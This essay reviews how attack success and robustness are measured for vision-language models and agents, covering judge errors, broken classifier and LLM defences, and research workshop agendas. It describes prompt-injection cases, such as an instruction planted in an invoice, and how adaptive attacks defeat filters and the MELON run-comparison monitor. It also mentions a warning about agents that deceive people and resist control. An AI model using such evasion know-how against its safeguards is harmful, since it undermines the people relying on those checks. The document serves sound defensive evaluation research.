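Whether to trust a model also depends on what the user needs from it. A model that refuses most medical questions may score well on safety but be useless in a clinic, and one that reads invoices well may read X-rays poorly. Before relying on a model, a hospital would need the model's error rates on scans from its own machines, broken down by patient group, and evidence that staff notice the model's errors.

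## How attack success and robustness are measured

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the predicted label changes and the perturbation stays within ε. Anyone with the network and the altered images can check both conditions and get the same result. For free text and agents' actions, evaluators have to choose a substitute for the label check.

### Substitutes for a changed label

*Keyword matching* checks whether the answer contains chosen words, and the result depends on how many must appear. When Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, the success rate was 69% if at least a quarter of the target's keywords had to appear, 50% if at least half did, and 20% if all did.

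*Similarity scoring* uses another model to rate how close the answer comes to what the attacker wanted. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for success at 0.3, as earlier work had done, and reported a 60% success rate on Astra. Reusing the threshold makes results easier to compare, but a score of 0.3 isn't the point at which an answer would mislead someone.

*Harmfulness judges* are models that take a request and an answer and classify whether the answer is harmful. In jailbreak research, they have largely replaced searching answers for particular phrases.

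*Completed actions* matter most for agents. Software checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an e-mail.

A single paper may need several definitions of attack success. Zhang, Ding and colleagues counted an image attack as successful if the model denied that the true object was in the picture, a prompt injection if the agent called the attacker's function, and a jailbreak if a judge model found the response harmful. A 50% success rate therefore means something different in each test.

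The same answer can also count as a successful attack under one criterion and a failed attack under another. Suppose a scanned invoice contains a planted instruction to send the payment to a different account, and the assistant answers: "The invoice is for 900 euros and asks me to send the money to a new account. I haven't paid it, because your records list a different one."

- An evaluator who searches for "900", "send" and "new account" finds all three and records a success.
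- A similarity model compares the answer with the attacker's goal, "I have sent 900 euros to the new account". It might give a score of 0.4, since the two differ mainly in the outcome. That is a success at a threshold of 0.3 and a failure at 0.5.
- A check of the payment log finds no payment and records a failure.

Judging the attack by the log gives the correct result here, but it can also be misleading. If the assistant had tried to pay the attacker but mistyped the account number, the log would show a failure even though the attacker had taken control. Liao and colleagues measured how often their computer-use agents attempted the attacker's task and how often they completed it, and the two rates differed widely.

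### How much 100 images can show

Zhao and colleagues' main tests use 100 pairs of images. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100, its true success rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a plausible range:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of tests, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.6$ and $n = 100$, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. With $n = 1{,}000$, it runs from 57% to 63%. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report a rate of 26% on Claude Opus 4 from only 57 images, which gives an interval of 17% to 39%.

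Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise than using a separate set for each, because images on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one attack succeeds on 60 and another on 40, with 25 images on which only the first succeeds and 5 on which only the second does. The difference of 20 percentage points then has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 7 if each attack had its own 100 images.

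Related test cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Liao and colleagues' 864 cases consist of four versions of each of 216 pairs of goals. If the outcomes of the four versions had a correlation of 0.5, the test would be about as informative as $864/(1 + 3 \times 0.5) \approx 346$ independent cases.

The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of test cases. Zhao and colleagues queried the commercial models with default sampling, so the same image can get a different answer each time. This may also explain some of the differences between their success rates for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, and repeating each query would show how much.

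### Errors by the judge

A judge's mistakes shift the reported rate in a predictable way. If $t$ is the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes, the reported rate is

$$r = t s + (1-t) f$$

With $t = 0.2$, $s = 1$ and $f = 0.1$, the judge correctly counts the 20% of attacks that succeed and wrongly counts a tenth of the 80% that fail, so the reported success rate is 28%. More test cases don't correct this error, because they only narrow the interval around 28%.

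Evaluators can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts to estimate $s$ and $f$. The true rate is then $t = (r-f)/(s-f)$, in this case $(0.28-0.1)/0.9 = 0.2$. Without the correction, the error is largest for good defences. A perfect defence would appear to let 10% of attacks through, and one that halved the true rate from 20% to 10% would appear to cut it only from 28% to 19%.

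Gallivanone and colleagues acknowledge that their judge makes errors in both directions, and advise readers to treat its scores as relative rather than absolute. But even a ranking is reliable only if the judge makes errors at similar rates on every model. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time on each of two models. The judge recognizes every success, but it also counts 5% of failures as successes on the first model and 15% on the second, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. The reported success rates would then be 24% and 32%.

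*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems with judges. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. If a defence filters outputs with a model much like the judge, it blocks the answers the judge would flag and lets through the ones the judge would miss, so it scores nearly perfectly whether or not it works. Human evaluation is a better standard but still imperfect, since people without expertise can't easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

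### Defences that passed weak tests

Even a perfect judge can only rate attacks that someone has tried. Researchers working on image classifiers learned this after a long series of defences did well in their own evaluations and then failed against attacks those evaluations had not included.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access but offered no proof. Seven owed their apparent robustness to distorted gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens:

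- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. A defence might round each brightness value to one of 16 levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can leave out the rounding when computing the gradient and put it back when testing the image.
- *Stochastic gradients* vary because the defence randomly alters the image or the network. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
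- *Exploding and vanishing gradients* often come from defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output. If each of 20 passes halves the gradient, less than a millionth of it remains.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that a defence's robustness may be overstated if it resists white-box attacks but falls to black-box ones. An attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it, so the white-box attack is probably failing to find inputs that would fool the model. Researchers made a checklist of this and four similar warning signs, and many treated a defence that showed none of them as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs don't cover every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

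By 2020 most researchers accepted that they should test defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

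### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The classifier field still wanted a common test, and in 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack. It runs four attacks that need no manual tuning. Three use gradients, and the fourth changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, so a defence can't stop it just by hiding its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all the attacks fail on it:

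$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(a)}) = y_i\big]$$

Here $x_i^{(a)}$ is image $i$ as altered by attack $a$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the classifier $f$ still gives the correct label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attacks each cause errors on 40 of 100 images, and 25 of those images are the same for both. Together they cause errors on 55 images, so robust accuracy is 45%, compared with 60% under either attack alone.

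RobustBench, from the same year, is a public ranking that applies AutoAttack to many classifiers with the same images and budgets. It mostly excludes defences that AutoAttack can't test fairly, such as those that add random noise. A model's score is lowered when someone finds a stronger attack. The scores are therefore upper limits on robustness that can be compared across models, though an adaptive attack may still lower them.

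Tests of multimodal models often average the success rates of different attacks, which can favour a model with one serious weakness. Gallivanone and colleagues call Gemma 4 clearly the most robust of the open models they tested. Its average attack success rate over the five attacks is 43%, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.8's 45%. But an attacker can choose the method, and the best one succeeds 96% of the time on Gemma 4 and 78% on Opus 4.8.

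### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) found that developers typically tested language model defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with standard search methods that they hadn't adapted to the defence. Developers of defences for classifiers had earlier made the same mistake. The paper presented stronger attacks on twelve of the language model defences, most of whose developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

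The three automated attacks all repeat the same loop. They propose an input, score the result, and use the most promising attempts to produce new ones. The *gradient* method replaces individual tokens. In *reinforcement learning*, a language model writes attacks and learns from their scores. In *search*, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, as in an evolutionary algorithm. The fourth kind of attack came from more than 500 people who took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

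The table gives the highest success rate reported for an automated attack on each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Best automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks trusted text with special delimiters | search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | search | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
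| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attacks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on attacks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | trains the model on attacks | search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | three separate filters | search | above 90% |
| PIGuard | filter | search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | reinforcement learning | every case |
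| MELON | runs the agent twice and compares its actions | search | 95% |

The results for MELON show how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. MELON repeats the agent's run with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent takes the same actions, they probably came from an instruction in the content it read. When the attacker didn't know about this second run, the search attack still succeeded 76% of the time, because some planted texts happened to take effect only in the real run. Once the attacker knew, the search soon produced texts designed to do this, and success rose to 95%.

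The human attackers beat every challenge in the competition, while the automated search attack succeeded in 69% of cases on a selected subset. This shows that a defence can survive automated search and still have weaknesses that people can find. It doesn't show that a typical person does better than the program, because the comparison is between one program and the combined efforts of hundreds of people.

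The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers plenty of computation and did not try to measure how much effort each defence adds. A filter that forces an attacker to make thousands of attempts might be worthwhile for a service that blocks accounts after ten, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results refute the near-zero success rates but don't show that the defences are worthless.

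All twelve defences were for text. Many image defences, including several of the test-time transformations described earlier, have the same gap in their testing, and an attacker who can alter pixels has at least as many options as one who can alter text.

### Has the problem become harder?

Rando and colleagues think the shift from classifiers to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The version of their paper published in 2026 is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

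An attack on a classifier needs a limit on how much the input can change, so that the correct answer stays the same. If an attacker turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Jailbreak researchers, by contrast, allow any input, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the input was. They often let the attacker retrain the model too. Without a limit, it is hard to say which attacks should count. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful text makes it produce that text but reveals no new weakness.

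The problems are harder to solve because text is discrete and harm has no exact formula for an attack to maximise. People still find attacks that programs miss, so developers can't automatically generate the worst cases and train on them the way Mądry and colleagues did with images. It is also unclear which inputs a guarantee should cover. Evaluation is also difficult because the judges are unreliable and developers need to check that a defence hasn't made the model less useful across an open-ended range of tasks.

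One reply that Rando and colleagues discuss is that progress is slow because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They largely accept this, but add that researchers who couldn't solve the toy problem in ten years have little hope of solving the real one unless they work on well-defined parts of it. Another reply is that jailbreaks are a simpler problem than misperception, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless questions.

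A third reply is that layers of filters and monitoring may reduce failures enough in practice. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but warn that outsiders can't properly test a complicated secret system. Finally, newer models are often harder to attack. Rando and colleagues say that this may be progress against average attacks, while the worst case has barely improved.

The argument that progress can't be measured is strongest for jailbreaks. For prompt injections, its proponents concede that the attacker's goal is often clear and that software can check whether the agent carried it out. Attacks that alter images still have a limit on how much the image may change, and a yes-or-no question about an object gives a clear result. Progress on such problems can be measured. Under the same strong attack, for example, LLaVA answered far more questions correctly with AdvXLCLIP-L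 than with the older FARE encoder, which is progress, though far from a solution.

Carlini co-wrote *Position*, *The Attacker Moves Second* and both studies of broken classifier defences, so the four papers' judgements about the state of the field are not independent. The successful attacks on those defences are stronger evidence than the judgements, because other researchers can repeat them.

### Closed models and automated red-teaming

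A company can update a commercial model or the filters around it without telling anyone. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time in March and 40% in June, outsiders can't tell whether the model has improved or the company has blocked that particular attack. Zhao and colleagues warn that the rates they report may change for this reason.

Researchers can limit the problem by recording the exact version, date and settings, and by running an older attack alongside the new one. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack alongside M-Attack-V2. Without that comparison, M-Attack-V2 would look weaker than M-Attack, because its success rate on GPT-6 Astra is lower than M-Attack's was on GPT-4o. The judge needs a fixed version too. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model that was also one of the models under attack. Gallivanone and colleagues used a public classifier, which others can run again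 later.

Fixed sets of attacks also become outdated as developers train against them. Automated red-teaming instead generates new attacks for each model. ARMs, a 2025 system for testing multimodal models, uses an agent that chooses and combines methods from a library of attacks, adapts them to the model's answers and stores the ones that worked. This is closer to how a real attacker works than a fixed list is, and it can cover far more cases than human testers. But each model faces different attacks, so a difference in scores may partly reflect how well the agent searched for attacks on each one.

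Repeated attempts also magnify the judge's errors. In their reinforcement-learning attack, Nasr and colleagues made 160 attempts per case, in 32 sessions of five. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of failed attacks as successes, independently each time, even a perfect defence would appear to fail in $1 - 0.99^{160} \approx 80\%$ of cases. Real errors are not independent, but an attacker program that learns from the judge's scores may also learn to cause errors. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

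### What a comparable benchmark would have to fix

A benchmark for multimodal models would need to fix the attacker's access, the perturbation budget and the number of attempts. Success rates after one attempt and after 100 measure different things, and a curve of success rate against number of attempts is more informative than either. The benchmark would also need one success criterion for each type of attack, and human checks on every model to estimate the judge's error rates.

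A measure of attack success also needs a rule for missing answers. Suppose 100 attacks produce 35 harmful answers, 35 refusals and 30 empty responses. The success rate is 35% if the evaluator counts empty responses as refusals, as Gallivanone and colleagues did, and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 35% figure describes the whole product, including its filters, while the 50% figure is closer to describing the model. Publishing the raw responses would let others apply either rule or rescore the answers with a better judge.

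Every security score also needs a measure of usefulness next to it, such as the share of harmless requests the model refuses.

The attacks are the hardest part to standardise. A fixed set makes scores comparable but encourages developers to defend against that set. Attacks adapted to each model are more realistic, but their results are harder to compare. Multimodal benchmarks could adopt RobustBench's compromise, which is to run a standard set of attacks on every model and lower a model's score whenever someone demonstrates a stronger attack. This would work best for open models, whose weights stay the same. A closed model's score would apply only to the version and date of the test, and the company would have to keep that version available so that others could check the score.

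## What workshops and surveys put on the research agenda

A benchmark can only cover problems that someone has decided to study, and workshops at the large conferences influence that decision. A group of researchers proposes a theme, publishes a call for papers and selects from the submissions. The accepted papers show what people were actually working on, which may differ from what the organisers hoped for in their call.

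### From image classifiers to agents at CVPR

CVPR, a large annual computer vision conference, has hosted a workshop on adversarial machine learning every year since 2019. The first, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2019), already discussed deployed systems such as self-driving cars, but most of the early work was narrower. At CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021), both contests were about image classifiers. In one, contestants attacked published defences with full access to the models. In the other, they could visibly change ImageNet pictures, as long as people still saw the same thing in them.

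The call for CVPR (2022) listed four topics: attacks on vision tasks, improving robustness, interpreting it, and "adversarial attacks for social good". As an example of the last topic, a paper from the following year used adversarial perturbations to protect watermarks. The theme for CVPR (2024) was "Robustness of Foundation Models". Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The organisers kept all four topics and added the robustness of foundation models and ways to measure it.

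CVPR's *The 5th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2025) had the theme "Foundation Models + X", meaning models specialised in a field such as driving or medicine. Its topic list differed from the previous one in a single line. Accepted papers included work on teams of drones and on driving systems that combine cameras with LiDAR.

The theme changed more in 2026, to "Safety of Vision-Language Agents". *The 6th Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* (CVPR 2026) stated that planted instructions and jailbreaks go beyond "traditional pixel-level perturbations" and can induce harmful actions. It also announced a contest on multimodal agents.

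To check whether papers followed this agenda, the table counts accepted papers whose titles name a model that links images and text, including CLIP and text-to-image generators.

| Year | Theme | Accepted papers | Papers on models that link images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Real-world computer vision systems | 21 | 1 |
| 2022 | Art of robustness | 24 | 1 |
| 2023 | Art of robustness | 13 | 1 |
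| 2024 | Robustness of foundation models | 14 | 3 |
| 2026 | Safety of vision-language agents | 10 | 5 |

Titles are a rough guide, but the shift is clear, though incomplete. In 2024, three of the 14 papers were about making altered images transfer better between models, a subject that predates foundation models. None of the ten titles from 2026 names a vision-language agent as the target of an attack. *SkillJect* comes closest, but it covers prompt injection against coding agents, which work mostly with text. ARMs, the red-teaming system described in the previous section, uses an agent as the attacker.

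Six of the ten papers from 2026 concern altered pictures or scenes, including the MirrorCheck and ATAC defences. Two of the six are about shadows on traffic signs, a topic that goes back to the 2022 shadow attack. Both come from overlapping teams that also contributed a third paper, so one group accounts for much of the continued interest in signs.

CVPR's official proceedings of *The 6th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2026) look even more traditional, because they contain only seven of the ten papers. ARMs, *SkillJect* and SafeGRPO are missing, possibly because their authors published them elsewhere. Without them, the proceedings include no paper on attacking an agent with planted instructions.

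Some delay between a workshop's theme and the papers it receives is unavoidable. In both 2024 and 2025, papers were due in March for a workshop in June, and much of the work must have begun before the organisers announced the theme. Older subjects also remain relevant to newer systems. An agent that drives a car has to read signs, and an agent that shops needs a vision encoder that is robust to altered product photos.

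### Workshops that widened the subject

ICML's *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) presented attacks largely as a way to make models more robust, explainable and fair. Two years later, NeurIPS's *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) turned to large multimodal models. It divided the subject into attacks on these models and defences for them, and the use of these models to attack and defend.

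That second half has since become ordinary practice. Language models wrote and refined many of the attacks in the tests of twelve text defences described earlier, and MirrorCheck uses an image generator to detect altered pictures. However, the 2024 call was less of a break than its introduction suggests. Eight of its 20 topics mention multimodal models, and most of the rest, such as new optimisation methods and provable robustness, would have suited a workshop on classifiers.

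ICML's *Trustworthy Multi-modal Foundation Models and AI Agents (TiFA)*, also from 2024, had agents in its title two years before CVPR's workshop did. Its organisers argued that trustworthiness "transcends adversarial robustness" and requires risk assessment and safeguards from development to use. They sought contributions on attacks and defences, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), watermarks for AI-generated material, protection against malicious fine-tuning, and regulation.

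ICCV's *Workshop on Safe and Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems* (2025), or SaFeMM-AI, started from the view that traditional safeguards fall short for multimodal models. It named hallucinations, privacy leaks and jailbreaks as the main concerns. In one of the invited talks, Yoshua Bengio warned of agents that deceive people and resist control. He proposed monitoring them with AI systems that have no goals of their own and could reject an agent's dangerous inputs or outputs.

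In a talk much closer to the field's origins, Florian Tramèr discussed how techniques from research on adversarial examples can produce efficient black-box attacks on vision-language models. This is one answer to the organisers of the *Trustworthy FMs Workshop*, also at ICCV, who asked whether classical insights can still guide work on foundation models. Tramèr also described "divergent memories", where a model has memorised something in one kind of input but has no concept of it in another. If this is common, a privacy test that uses only text questions could miss what a model remembers from pictures.

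At ICML 2026, Ni and Goyal addressed failures that occur without an attacker. They asked how models degrade when images or text shift, whether developers can predict such failures before release, and what theory applies across several kinds of input. The 2021 CVPR call had already included such distribution shifts, and a 2020 workshop at ECCV, another vision conference, was about half-hidden objects, unusual poses and weather. With multimodal models, an input may also be missing, as when a video arrives without sound or a question without its picture. A classifier that takes only images has no equivalent problem.

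### How selection rules shape a survey's counts

Surveys count published work, so they can be used to check workshop themes. Of the 65 studies in the tables of Jain and colleagues, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio, and only 4 specifically involve video. Thirty-six assume black-box access, only 4 assume gray-box access, and 9 test more than one level of access.

These figures depend heavily on which papers the survey includes. Jain and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for peer-reviewed work in English that tests an attack on a multimodal model with a language model at its core. This excludes work on classifiers, object detectors and speech recognisers, and so nearly all the traffic-sign research. Most of the older work on fooling speech recognition is also missing, which makes audio look like a smaller field than it is. The survey omits failures without an attacker, so it can't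 measure how much attention researchers give to distribution shift. Because it also excludes preprints, it lags behind a field that moves quickly.

To make sure they covered attacks through audio, Jain and colleagues ran extra searches for them. This would tend to raise the count, but they still found only nine.

The count of nine includes two attacks on speech recognition, from 2017 and 2018, that seem to break the survey's own rule against audio-only systems. Without them the count is seven. A different group of seven studies involves no images or video. It includes the same two speech recognition attacks and two studies that target only text, which leaves three studies of attacks on a multimodal model through sound without pictures.

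The survey's black-box category includes transfer attacks, which usually rely on gradients from a surrogate model. AttackVLM and the attack on Bard are both in this category. The label describes only what the attacker can see of the target, and the attack may still require skill and a GPU. A high black-box figure therefore does not necessarily mean that most researchers now study attackers with realistic access.

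### Open problems and who names them

Several surveys end with similar lists of open problems, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the same people are involved in the surveys and workshops. Bo Li helped organise the CVPR workshop in 2021 and gave invited talks there in 2022, 2024 and 2026. She and Chaowei Xiao, another regular speaker, co-wrote the review by Sun and colleagues. Alina Oprea co-wrote the NIST taxonomy and gave a keynote at the NeurIPS workshop.

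Jain and colleagues identify fragmented evaluation as a problem, and consider it worst outside image-text models. In their own summary table, results are given variously as an attack success rate, a drop in accuracy, a similarity score or a share of garbled output, and one entry reads only "High Success Rate". Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) wrote their survey, *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, for people who build and deploy models, and similarly complain that the literature is too fragmented for these readers to digest.

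Researchers have made some progress on shared vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of a model's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition of their taxonomy devotes much more space to generative models. Cisco co-authors note that the previous edition focused on predictive AI, the category that includes classifiers. Shared terms let two teams check that they assumed the same attacker, but the teams may still use different images, budgets and judges. *PHANTOM* goes further by running fixed sets of attacks on 15 models with one public judge, but it covers only jailbreaks.

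Jain and colleagues warn that defences often suit one class of attack and may not carry over to other inputs or settings. Sun and colleagues reviewed 229 works and similarly found that existing defences often protect a single route through the system or kind of input, and that the alignment between inputs has too little protection.

To put different attacks on one scale, they borrow the Shannon–Hartley theorem from communications engineering:

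$$C = B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

The Shannon–Hartley formula, $C = B \log_2(1 + S/N)$, gives the highest rate $C$ at which a channel can reliably carry information, where $B$ is bandwidth, $S$ is signal power and $N$ is noise power. Sun and colleagues treat the model as the channel. Altered pixels raise $N$. Text drawn inside a picture lowers $S$, because a model may recognise the same message less well as an image than as typed text. The links between an agent and other software make up $B$. If $S/N$ is 3, the logarithm is 2. An attack that triples the noise lowers $S/N$ to 1 and the logarithm to 1, so capacity halves. A defence that only cleans up pixels addresses $N$ but not $S$ or $B$.

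They mainly recommend restricting $B$, for example by limiting which actions an agent can take. This fits the evidence on planted instructions, but the formula doesn't really support it. Halving the bandwidth also halves the capacity, which in this framework is what the attacker wants. The equation doesn't separate useful traffic from harmful traffic, and nobody has a way to measure the "signal power" of a photograph in this sense, so the formula is useful for sorting attacks but not for calculating anything.

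Some defences are broader than a filter for one known attack. Jain and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Sharma, Gupta and Grossman, in which a developer specifies what kind of image an application should receive. An invoice assistant would reject a holiday photo or a page of instructions, regardless of who sent it or why. A sentence planted on a genuine invoice would pass that check, so the method adds a second stage that looks for injections. Robust encoders also show some breadth. One described earlier was trained against misperception and also reduced toxic answers to jailbreak images, although it did worse than ordinary CLIP on foggy images.

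**Thin coverage beyond images.** Kapoor and colleagues show the gaps in a grid that pairs the attacked input with the affected kind of data, across text, audio, images and video. Excluding attacks that stay within one kind, each type of attack has 12 possible pairs. The grid lists published work on 8 pairs for optimised inputs, 6 for poisoning and 3 for membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a particular item was in the training data. It lists none for model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training data.

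A square may be empty because there is little to attack. Few models, for example, take in speech and produce video. The studies that Jain and colleagues review already include tests with accented speech and with harmful cues spread across video frames. Most of the work on sound and video measures attacks, however, and defences remain scarcer than they are for pictures.

**Guarantees for whole systems.** Proofs of robustness have advanced only for parts of a model. Jain and colleagues cite faster randomised smoothing for the encoders of vision-language models (VLMs) and a method for certifying medical VLMs. They think a guarantee covering fusion, text generation and instruction-following is out of reach for now. The NIST taxonomy discusses theoretical limits on robustness and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Better benchmarks can measure this trade-off but not remove it.

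### Do real attackers compute gradients?

All these lists assume that the attacks deserve study. Some researchers have doubted this for years, at least for small changes to pixels. Under the standard rules, an attacker receives a picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, noted that people often justify defences on security grounds, but argued that the security case for these rules is much weaker than for other possible rules. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter, for instance, can crop it, draw on it or choose a different one, and need not keep every pixel within 8/255 of an original.

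Gilmer and colleagues suggested that research on small perturbations continue, but be presented as a contribution to machine learning in general. They asked anyone who claims to improve security to model a threat that could really occur. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raised further doubts. It found it unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed vision systems and pointed out that attackers have other methods. An award talk at AdvML (2021), a workshop for researchers in the field, was titled "Does Adversarial Machine Learning Research Matter?"

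Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues gave the criticism its best-known form in a 2022 position paper called "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the paper's team from universities and industry could not identify an attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack. (Anderson later co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, so the critics are hardly outsiders.)

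*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring very little benefit in software that detects intrusions into computer networks. An intruder can't see the model's weights and usually can't send it test queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so attackers can't adjust each one freely, as they could with pixels. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are far more practical for them.

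A lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks with altered images are rare than it would be for break-ins. Victims who notice a break-in may investigate it, but a successful invisible change to a picture looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. Still, the critics have a good argument that attackers have no reason to use harder methods if easy ones work.

### What defenders of small-perturbation research reply

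Carlini and colleagues reply that a model which fails under such narrow conditions will also fail under realistic ones, but they also offer an argument that doesn't depend on security. A scientific claim has to be one that an experiment could contradict. "This network is robust" doesn't qualify, because its proponents can dismiss any counterexample as unfair, whereas a single stronger attack can refute "This network keeps 45% accuracy under any change of up to 8/255." On this argument, the perturbation budget is valuable because it is precise, whether or not real attackers would stay within it. Gilmer and colleagues could accept this, since it justifies studying small perturbations as machine learning research.

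*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that a real attacker might not use gradients, and could instead follow the same procedure but try random changes and keep the best. In its experiments, the gradient effectively picked out the points that matter, and trying more candidates beyond a certain number helped little. This suggests that gradients are a shortcut to weaknesses a patient attacker could find anyway, and that using them saves researchers time.

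How far this reply applies depends on the target. Random search needs feedback, and someone outside a company's network gets none from its intrusion detector. A commercial chatbot, however, answers anyone with an account, and the attack that asks a model to compare two versions of a picture uses those answers to guide its search. Developers have also published many encoders that can serve as surrogates. Gradient attacks therefore face much lower practical obstacles against multimodal models than against network detectors, which makes them feasible, though not necessarily attractive to attackers.

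### Does the turn to agents answer the critics?

Research on agents meets Gilmer and colleagues' request better than most earlier work did. Wu and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both test attacks by an ordinary seller or website user who has a clear goal and limited access, and software can check whether the attack succeeded. Planting text also doesn't require the model's gradients.

The turn to agents helps much less with Apruzzese and colleagues' question of what attackers actually do. Researchers invented the hostile goals in these benchmarks, and a workshop theme adds no records of real incidents. To answer that question, someone would have to collect cases from companies and their customers and compare them with the attacks in the literature. The cases might show that readable text in a web page causes most of the harm, or that attackers mostly steal passwords instead of attacking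 the model.

Researchers who study small perturbations have also begun testing them on agents. In Wu and colleagues' tests, plain text in a listing worked more often than optimised images, even when the attacker had the gradients of the agent's captioner. A seller who can do either would choose the text, as the critics would predict. That choice could change if detectors become good at catching readable instructions, because an altered photo contains none.
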